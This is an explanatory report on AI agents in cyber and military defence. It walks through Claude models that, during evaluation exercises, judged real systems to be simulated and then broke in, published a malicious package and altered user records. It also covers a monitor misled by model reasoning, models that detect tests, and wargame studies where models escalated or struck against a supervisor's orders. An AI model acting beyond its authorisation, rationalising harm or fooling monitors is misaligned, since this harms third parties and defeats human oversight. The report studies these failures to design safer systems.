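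Skill and scale have also become weaker clues that a state is behind an attack. Investigators used to treat a fast, complex attack on many targets as a sign of a well-funded state. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes how AI now lets smaller groups automate and expand their attacks. A financial motive doesn't rule out a state either, given North Korea's record of hacking for money.

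The starting probability has to change as well. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75 per cent had links to states. As an illustration, if 150 of 200 incidents came from states, and other attackers then tripled their 50 to 150 while the number from states stayed the same, the states' share would fall to half. An agent that still assumed 75 per cent would blame governments too often. An agent that cut its estimate too far could miss a state attack hidden among conspicuous criminal ones. The NCSC says that current AI tools are easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier.

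An attacker who uses AI can leave evidence of their identity. CrowdStrike got its lead on the South Korean case from the attacker's own sessions with an AI coding tool. In one session, somebody asked for a résumé describing the hacking results and supplied an age, a location in southern China and a Telegram account. The company still could not identify the attacker for certain. Such records are harder to get when an attacker uses models from Chinese companies, which, according to Lee, do not report criminal use of their products. In July 2026, AI agents broke into at least 85 Taiwanese government accounts in four days, and the security company that studied the attack could not determine which model the agents used.

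Ordinary faults add to the confusion. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) describes a few days in mid-November when Microsoft 365 failed, American aviation authorities grounded flights nationwide, and customers of large banks had trouble using their accounts. Some of the National Security Agency's internal systems also failed during routine maintenance. In the same few days, the FBI published its warning about Artex, and hackers separately inserted malicious code into websites linked to at least 178 organisations. Investigators traced several of the outages to technical problems, and no evidence connected any of them to Artex. A monitoring agent that combined the outages, the hacked websites and the FBI's warning into one alert could easily have reported a coordinated attack on the United States.

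## How AI models behave when the situation is unclear

An agent chooses its next step using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model therefore partly determines whether the agent reports a week of outages as bad luck or as an attack. There are two kinds of evidence on how these models behave when their circumstances are unclear. In 2026 several of them broke into real organisations during what their instructions described as an exercise, and researchers have also had models play governments in crises. The break-ins are the stronger evidence because they harmed real organisations, but none of the models involved had to decide whether a war had begun.

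### Four exercises that reached real organisations

Before the American company Anthropic releases a new Claude model, it tests how well the model can hack. It often uses a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret piece of information, the flag, on a machine set up for the purpose. In July 2026 a rival company, OpenAI, disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January.

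Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in exercises built by an outside firm had left a connection open. The instructions did not specify which machines were off limits, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions. The models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read what each one had treated as evidence.

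Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside computers ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identity, which were genuine. The computers' clocks also showed 2026, which probably looked invented because the model's training data ended earlier. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

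If fighting breaks out after an agent's training data ends, the agent could also mistake the first news reports for part of a simulated scenario.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. It found the open connection and tested whether the internet was real. A website's security certificate matched the published original, which suggested the internet was real. But a well-known page was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, which the model took as signs of a simulation. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It broke into one company's systems, later recognised the company's name, and stopped.

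In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. The model's reasoning described the company's website and users as real, but it still downloaded and altered user records. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the names nearly matched and it could reach the site.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but the quit command failed because of a second configuration error. The model then entered an outside organisation's machine. In its reasoning, it never called the setting a simulation and mostly described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. About 1 per cent of its reasoning passages mentioned that the machines might belong to somebody else.

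Mythos 5 and the research model were wrong about the facts, while Opus 4.7 had the main fact right but misjudged what it was allowed to do. More evidence that the company was real would not have corrected that mistake, just as a dispute about what counts as an armed attack can't be settled with better sensors.

### Two accounts of the same events

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure in the models' values (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). The company reasoned that the models had been misinformed about their internet access and had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, arguably with good reason. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped on its own.

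By September, Anthropic had changed its view. In a much longer assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It now found that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Some of the evidence for bias comes from a test in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's commands, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies whether the results looked real,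 and nobody had asked the original. But the original described the results as part of a simulation after 72 per cent of its actions, so it had not just overlooked the question.

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it settled on its plan, the model said they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15 per cent by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package about 1,150 actions later, even though it had seen more of the real internet by then.

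When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. For example, before one preparatory step it estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most when asked why it was proceeding.

Even those figures would not have justified continuing. If harming a real company is 500 times as bad as failing an exercise, then by the rule used earlier for alarms, the model should continue only if the chance that the company is real is below 1 in 501, or about 0.2 per cent. A model that estimates probabilities accurately would still be dangerous if it acted whenever harm seemed unlikely.

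Anthropic found no single cause. Many of the tasks used to train its models are simulations, which may make the models too quick to conclude that they are in one. The company also thinks it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a job could not be done. On a test that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

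The July account was still right that the incidents would not have happened if the connection had been closed. But the false statement about internet access can't explain all the unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

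Anthropic wrote both accounts of its own models, and language models did much of the grading for the second. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. It gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information.

### What made the models stop

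To find out why the models had behaved as they did, Anthropic took the record of each of the first three incidents up to a chosen point, changed one detail, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Change to the record | Share of re-runs that went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the setting was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
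| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's instruction prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | None, from the point where it had originally stopped | 94.5% over the next ten actions |
| Research model | Inserted a statement in its reasoning that the setting was real | 0% |

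At the point shown in the table, signs that the situation was real raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it. This is a weakness in a system meant for uncertain situations, because on a night like the one on the Baltic, such a statement is unlikely to arrive until long after the system has had to act.

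Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission, and follow-up questions had a similar effect. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised to enter the company's system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not. It questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of re-runs without such prompting. An agent may therefore be able to recognise that it lacks permission but still not raise the question itself.

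The research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs, so its decision to stop, which had looked like progress in July, was rare. Anthropic points out that it might still have stopped eventually. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5 per cent chance, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if its reasons for continuing stayed the same, it might never have stopped.

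The timing of a reminder also mattered. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if three of its own turns came in between. If other models behave the same way, a midnight notice that the country is still at peace may have little effect by three in the morning, after an agent has taken hundreds of steps.

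Instructions that let the research model end an impossible task without penalty worked better. With them, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. In re-runs from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40 per cent of the time.

A weakness of these re-runs is that the model starts with a long record of its own earlier actions and may simply continue the pattern, though an agent working through the night at a power company would have such a record too.

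A model's explanations can also mislead whoever is checking it. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A duty officer who reads an agent's explanation before looking at the raw data could be misled in the same way.

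### A rebuilt exercise with newer models

Anthropic also built a fully simulated exercise with similar features, in which a model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, respectively.

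The newer models clearly improve on Mythos 5, but the figures don't show steady progress. The released version of Opus 4.6, which is older than any of these three, took a severely harmful action in 21 per cent of runs. Results also depend on the task. In coding tasks that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its closed environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

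In every run where the model took a severely harmful action, it had described something about the setting as fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but claimed the people it met were bots or actors. These conclusions were correct because the whole exercise was simulated, so the results are hard to apply to real systems. The program running the exercise was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary task.

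### How far this applies to mistaking peace for war

Mistaking reality for an exercise is a different error from mistaking peace for war, but in both, a belief about the general situation makes forbidden actions seem permitted, and new evidence is then interpreted to fit that belief. Similarly, the crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack and reported that a climbing airliner was diving. NORAD's 1979 false alarm was the reverse of the Claude incidents, because simulated data appeared on a live display and officers had to consider whether it showed a real attack.

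The incidents can't show how often a defensive agent would wrongly conclude that a war had begun, or how far it would go afterwards, because the Claude models' situation differed in important ways. Nobody had asked them to judge whether a state was attacking, or to defend anything. They had orders to attack, faced no opponent and could have stopped without putting anyone in danger, whereas a defensive agent might let people be hurt by waiting. A defensive agent that made this mistake would also know that the people on the other side were real, and might be more careful for that reason.

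These results are better evidence about false premises. Two of the models kept interpreting what they found in light of what they had been told at the start. If an operator tells an agent that the country is in a state of conflict and forgets to correct this when the alert ends, later signs of calm may have little effect on the agent. The same error could happen if a real attack begins while armed forces or power companies are holding a drill. An agent that mistook the attack for part of the drill could ignore it, or respond more aggressively than it would if it expected real consequences.

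### Language models playing governments

Researchers have tested models on war and peace more directly in simulations. The earliest widely cited study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. Eight invented nations, all played by the same model, spent 14 simulated days choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games began calmly, while others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times.

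All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Their escalation followed no predictable pattern. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, though most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. They also describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models, some designed to reason at length before answering. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and in simulations models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

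#### A deadline in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored on a scale where 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 the threat of a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

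The players knew of a deadline in 12 matches and of none in the other nine. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation score was 175 without a deadline, a level that meant nuclear posturing, and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four matches without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. A designer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it very restrained. An automated defence may often put a model under this kind of time pressure, since such a defence has to act before a missile lands or a malicious program erases the disks.

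Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since the matches with deadlines also had different stakes. The game's rules also favour escalation. Each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the more escalatory action, and a big enough lead wins the match. In some scenarios, the player was told that the opportunity might not come again. A model playing to win under these rules would have good reason to escalate, so the game can't show that it would give a real government the same advice. The rules also make it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight options for conceding, since conceding would have lost territory.

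The game's accidents may be its most useful part for judging automated defences. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the player whose move had changed knew that this was an accident. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a lower action and an accident raised it. One of those choices, scored 725, was a series of nuclear strikes that the model had described as "strictly limited". A smaller accident is enough to start an all-out war when a player is already near the top of the scale. Models also tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that the other side might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

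Payne's game had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. RAND had already found, in a wargame with human players, that machine speed could cause unintended escalation.

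#### How much depends on the wording

If framing matters so much, a user may be able to make a model escalate less by changing a few words. Elbaum and Panter tested this on a small model, Mistral-7B, in a version of the game by Rivera and colleagues that began calmly. They ran the game ten times for each change and scored every nation's actions, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

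| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Told the model to think about balancing its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lowered the randomness setting from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Instructing the models to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because someone with no technical training can make such changes at no cost.

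The experiment suggests that the amount of escalation depends heavily on the set-up, but the evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Even with the best instruction, the average escalation score was 6.5 on the last day, so the nations were still escalating. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. And if fewer than fifty words of instruction can cut escalation by more than half, a careless or hostile change to the instructions might raise it by as much. A low randomness setting also makes the model's responses easier for an opponent to predict.

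In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) measured which facts in a crisis description most affect a model's answer. He wrote 640 versions of five crises by varying seven details, and asked GPT-4o mini 100 times for each version how strongly it favoured invading, from 0 to 100. The average answer was about 35. Raising the stated chance of a quick victory from 30 per cent or less to 70 per cent or more added about 23 points, and raising public support from 25 to 65 per cent added about 26. Higher expected deaths among civilians and among soldiers each lowered the score by only 5 to 10 points.

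Other models mostly gave the greatest weight to the same two details, though their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. An official may therefore largely determine the advice by choosing the model and entering the chance of victory. A government that uses such a system needs to check the estimates in the prompt as carefully as the recommendation.

All these models have newer successors, and Payne expected the ones he tested to be replaced soon. That weakens any claim about what a particular product will do, but the findings still matter because a replacement may behave worse, as Mythos 5 did compared with Opus 4.6. A developer's update can also change how an agent behaves after its owner has tested it.

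### Following a real war as it unfolded

The Iran war of 2026 let researchers test AI models on a real crisis that wasn't in the models' training data. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March. For each moment, they gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, news articles published before it. They asked the models 42 questions whose answers could be checked against later events, such as whether Iran would retaliate, and five broader questions that were repeated at every moment. The models had to give their reasoning and a probability.

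On the eve of the war, the models all described the crisis as having gone beyond routine threats. They wrote that the United States had sent so many forces that it would lose credibility by withdrawing them without a major concession. But when asked separately whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave much more weight to reports of progress in talks and treated the military build-up as a way to gain leverage. Claude's two answers were more consistent. A minister who asked GPT-5.4 or Gemini only one of these questions could have been misled about how the model assessed the evidence.

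The models also weighted the evidence differently. After missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus, Gemini rated Britain as fairly likely to join the war, citing opposition politicians who were demanding it. Claude and GPT-5.4 relied more on the fact that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had withdrawn its ships from the Gulf. The researchers found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political situations with many actors.

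One recurring question was whether the conflict would become a global war. The models first interpreted this as direct fighting between the great powers, which none of them predicted. As more countries became involved and energy supplies suffered, the models began to describe a "globalized regional war" that could do comparable damage. Their definition had changed along with the facts. An agent that has to report every hour whether hostilities have begun could change its answer in the same way unless its instructions specify a fixed test.

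The paper is mainly a close reading of the models' answers, and Li and colleagues say it isn't meant as a benchmark. The models may also have drawn on later news despite the limit on it. In an answer assigned to 28 February, Claude discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the paper's timeline places on 3 March. The models only answered questions, so the study can't show what they would have done with control of a weapon or a network.

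### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently in all these experiments because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose its reasoning mentions that possibility in nine tests out of ten. The model may mention it without concluding that it is true. And because the possibility is true in every test, a designer would also need to know how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested during real work. If the rate is the same, these mentions don't show that the model can tell a test from real work.

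A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort results in either direction. Anthropic warns that models may learn to recognise tests and behave better during them, which would make a dangerous model look safe. The opposite seemed to happen in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, where the models did severe harm only when they had described something as fake. That could make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a setting it accepted as real. A model's test scores can't simply be adjusted up or down, because nobody knows which effect is larger for a given model.

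The problem may be worst for rare events such as the start of a war. Suppose that copies of a model encounter 1,000 simulated attacks of this kind in training and testing for every real one. When the power company's agent detects erased disks, a cut cable and a drone in one night, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is in another simulation, before it considers any other evidence. That estimate could be sound and still lead to disaster when the attack is real.

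An agent is safer if it acts the same way whether it believes an incident is a test or real. Making it better at spotting tests would not solve the problem, because some doubt would always remain and a real attack will often look staged. Before installing the agent, the power company could run the same incident several times, telling the agent in some runs that it is a drill and in others that it is real. If the agent blocks the program in both cases but enters a foreign server only when told that it is a drill, the company has found a fault, whatever the agent says it believed.

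## Writing the rules the system follows

Several of the Claude models that broke into real organisations had reached a conclusion about the general situation and then acted as if it gave them permission. A defensive agent that concluded a war had begun could do the same. Its owners can guard against this by writing rules under which the system's own conclusions never expand what it is allowed to do. To do so, they have to keep four kinds of information separate.

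### Four separate records

| Record | Example for the border weapon at half past two | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed facts | An object crossed the border at 180 km/h and sends no transponder signal | The sensors, and people who correct them |
| Estimated probability of attack | 30 per cent | The estimating software |
| Posture | Peace | A named authority |
| Permitted responses | Track and warn; fire only if it is about to hit people | The officials who approved the rules beforehand |

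To choose a response, the software first lists the responses permitted under the current posture. It removes any whose factual conditions, such as confirmation by a second sensor, have not been met. Then it removes any that require a higher probability than the estimated one. The estimate can't add a response to the list.

Errors follow when an interpretation ends up in the record of observations. On the *Vincennes*, one operator's guess, "F-14", appeared on the main display as fact. A monitoring agent would make the same mistake if it wrote "coordinated attack" in its event log when its sensors had recorded only a broken cable and a drone.

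A change in posture can also distort the software's estimate of the probability of attack. Suppose a single alarm puts that probability at 8 per cent, and a cautious officer raises the posture because of it. If the software counts the raised posture as a second independent alarm of the same quality, its estimate rises to 89 per cent, although there is no new evidence. Each order that changes the posture should therefore list the evidence behind it, so that the software doesn't count it twice.

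### What a change of posture does

Air-defence crews already use a simple posture system, called weapons control status, that does not require them to decide whether a war has begun. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The settings differ mainly in how a crew should treat an unidentified aircraft.

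US standing rules of engagement give a unit at least the right to defend itself against a hostile act or hostile intent at every posture. A warship's defences built on that principle could have engaged incoming Iranian missiles on 4 May 2026, regardless of what the president had told Congress three days earlier.

American military networks have their own scale, the cyber protection conditions. As the level rises, staff concentrate on protecting fewer, more critical functions. Most of the burden falls on the network's own users, whereas moving an air-defence unit from "hold" to "free" puts outsiders in danger. Sending a single national alert level to every automated system would therefore be a mistake, because "heightened alert" might mean extra login checks at the power company but give systems at the border permission to shoot. Each system needs its own posture and a written list of what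 that posture changes.

### Tightening on evidence, loosening on orders

One proposal for controlling these changes would let a system make its own limits stricter when the evidence calls for it, but loosen them only on an authenticated order. Making a limit stricter means giving up a response that could hurt outsiders, or adding a check before using it. If the border weapon is at "tight" and picks up an airliner's transponder nearby, it may switch to "hold", the stricter setting, on its own. A cable failure in the Gulf of Finland, however suspicious the timing, would not allow it to switch from "hold" to "tight" without an order.

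A system that wrongly loosens its limits may attack another country's aircraft or a hospital's server. Wrongly tightening them may let an attack through, which can also kill people, but an officer who notices in time can restore the earlier limits. The rule would also have prevented the kind of reasoning seen in the 2026 incidents.

An attacker can exploit the rule, though. If an airliner's signal is enough to make the weapon hold fire, an attacker can fit a drone with a transponder that imitates that signal. To limit the damage, designers should make the system alert an officer whenever it tightens its own limits, and should never allow it to stop defending against something about to hit people.

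It also isn't always obvious which option is more cautious. A security engineer may think it cautious to disconnect a heating plant's controls from the network, but doing so could leave a hospital without heat in January. The designer has to decide which option is more cautious for each response by considering who outside the network could be hurt.

An order that loosens any restriction needs more than a valid password to count as authenticated. It should identify the person who gave it, the legal test that person applied, the systems and area it covers, and when it ends. It should also carry a serial number that no earlier order has used, and the system should check the order over a second channel. The destroyer in Montgomery's scenario has a physical control of this kind. Its missiles can't leave the launcher until someone turns a key, so a message or software fault alone couldn't release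 them.

### What US policy on autonomous weapons requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever these weapons use force. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or ask an operator before continuing. The directive doesn't set separate rules for peace and war, and leaves that distinction to the rules of engagement.

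Its definitions are useful for writing a specification. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised one can do the same, but a person can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories. Changing a weapon's posture can change its category, so the specification should give the category for each posture.

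That affects who has to approve the weapon. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before forces receive them. An exception covers operator-supervised systems that target equipment and defend a staffed base or a crewed vessel against urgent or massed attacks. The Baltic weapon would probably qualify while it protected only a barracks from incoming drones. If a higher posture let it shoot at any drone that crossed the border, it might no longer qualify, because an intruding drone has not necessarily attacked anything. US commanders may not use a system outside the exception without senior approval, so raising the posture could violate the directive.

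The directive's testing rules are a practical argument against adding a fourth posture for the gray zone. The directive describes a weapon's status as an "operating state" and requires separate tests for each new or revised state. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. With three postures, there are six possible changes from one to another. If the link to headquarters can be up or down in each posture, there are six states and 30 possible changes. A fourth posture would raise those totals to eight states and 56 changes.

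The directive's weak point is the word "appropriate", which it never defines. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security concerns about these weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase into its draft defence bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what such judgment would look like. Past reviews offer little guidance either, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

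A designer can make the phrase more specific by working out how long a person has for each decision. An operator with 20 seconds to veto one shot has time to look at the track and call someone. If 30 drones arrive in a minute, the same operator has two seconds for each.

The text may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, and no revised version seems to have appeared publicly since. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the monitoring agent on the Baltic, which fires nothing, would come closer to counting as part of a weapon if its reports fed directly into the system at the border.

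### Three ways to encode caution

Designers can write caution into a system as fixed rules tied to the posture, as principles that an AI model applies with its own judgment, or as a mix of both.

Fixed rules are the easiest to test. Researchers have worked on writing rules of engagement in a form that software can read, which works well for places, times and lists of permitted targets. "Hostile intent" is harder to translate because someone has to replace it with things a sensor can measure, which might be "approaching, from a military airfield, and not answering the radio". Iran Air flight 655 met all three conditions, so a system following that rule could pass every software test and still shoot down an airliner, even though the rule is clear.

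A model working under written principles can take account of things that nobody put in the rules, such as a drone flying back the way it came or a server name that suggests a clinic. Two published examples of such principles, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, both ask the companies' models to take extra care before actions that are hard to undo. That caution suits a system that may be wrong about whether a war has started.

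The principle helps only if the model recognises that it applies. A model that mistakes a company's database for part of an exercise may see nothing that needs undoing. In the re-runs of the 2026 incidents, an operator's explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 every time, so a written limit was more reliable than the model's own judgment.

In a mixed system, fixed rules set the outer limit and the model chooses within it. The model may decline a permitted response but can't use a forbidden one. Something outside the model has to enforce the limit. The power company's agent, for example, should have no tools or passwords for entering outside machines, and a separate program should check each command before it runs. These safeguards make the outcome depend much less on the agent's assessment of what is happening that night.

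This is the best of the three for the cyber-defence agent, though it leaves two problems. The model can still choose badly among permitted responses, for instance by isolating so many office computers that nobody can run the plant. It can also refuse a lawful order. The White House memorandum instructs American security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The public text doesn't settle whether this covers a model that refuses because of its developer's principles. A government that wants a model to be able to decline should write down what happens when it does, such as passing the decision to a duty officer.

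Fixed rules are enough for the border weapon. It has few possible actions and very little time to choose one, so a language model's judgment would add more uncertainty than it removed.

### Whether a leader may delegate the start of a war

In her 2024 paper *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, Ashley Deeks asks whether a leader who lets a machine use force has in effect handed it the decision to start a war. In a UVA Law Q&A, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she compares this with earlier delegations to people. President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without seeking approval each time. Even these delegations raise unsettled questions, including whether the Constitution allows them and whether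 Congress may limit them or at least require notice of them.

Deeks is concerned that delegation can weaken civilian control of the military, that the delegate may not do what the president would have wanted, and that it can become hard to tell who really made the decision.

A machine follows its instructions more exactly than a general does, so it dilutes the president's authority less, but only in situations the president foresaw. A general who receives a strange order or radar picture can call and ask about it, and can guess that the president wouldn't want a war over a stray drone. The last concern is worse with machines, because the person who effectively made the decision may be an engineer who set a number years earlier. In a brief in Erskine's policy report, Deeks recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions about whether domestic law allows such delegation and under what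 standards. The country on the Baltic would need to check its own constitution, which may reserve the decision to parliament.

The case for delegating rests on speed, and speed matters differently for missiles and for computer networks.

#### Missile defence

In Montgomery's scenario, the crew has less than five seconds between the call to battle stations and the first impact, which is too little time for any captain to make a considered decision. If the ship's defences need permission to fire, whoever chose that setting has in practice already decided that the ship will take the hit. Letting the defences fire without permission is also a human decision made in advance, so the people who choose the setting are deciding how much the defences may do on their own.

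Shooting down a missile in flight usually hurts nobody and would hardly count as starting a war. Firing at the aircraft or base that launched it is a much larger step and can usually wait a little longer. The rule can allow the weapon to intercept missiles automatically but require a person to decide whether to attack the aircraft or base.

Very fast weapons are also easier to tell apart from civilian aircraft. A missile skimming the sea at three times the speed of sound can't be an airliner. Ordinary cruise missiles are harder to distinguish because they fly at about an airliner's speed. Iran's military said its operator mistook flight 752 for one. Software can also detect a missile that isn't there, as the Patriot did in 2003. Checking a second, independent sensor is therefore worth a small delay, even in a system built for speed.

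In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but that close combat on the ground depends on judgment that machines lack. In Afghanistan in 2009, he led a platoon of US Army Rangers whose snipers and machine-gunners all reported the enemy in one place, and radio intercepts seemed to confirm this. He authorised them to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

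His distinction holds for the street, but the sky is less orderly than he suggests when peace and war overlap. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle beneath a scheduled air route. Airspace becomes simple enough for automatic firing mainly when someone has closed it to airliners, so the rules should require that closure before the system can fire automatically.

The argument for automatic interception doesn't extend to nuclear retaliation. Deeks mentions a command system that could launch nuclear weapons on its own if it detected an imminent attack, but such a launch wouldn't stop the missiles already on their way. In the report by Erskine, Benjamin Zala recommends that states use AI-assisted warnings only for limited tasks, such as calculating evasive manoeuvres.

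#### Cyber response

A disk-erasing program can also finish before anyone reads the alert. But the responses that have to be this fast, such as blocking the program and isolating machines, take place on the owner's own network, so no head of state has to delegate authority for them.

In Deeks's much more serious cyber example, a state could allow its systems to respond to an attack on its military bases by setting off implants it had hidden in the attacker's equipment, and these could cause physical damage. An implant placed two years earlier may now be in a machine with a different use or owner. The implants would often cause damage only after the attack had already had its effect, so waiting an hour may do little harm.

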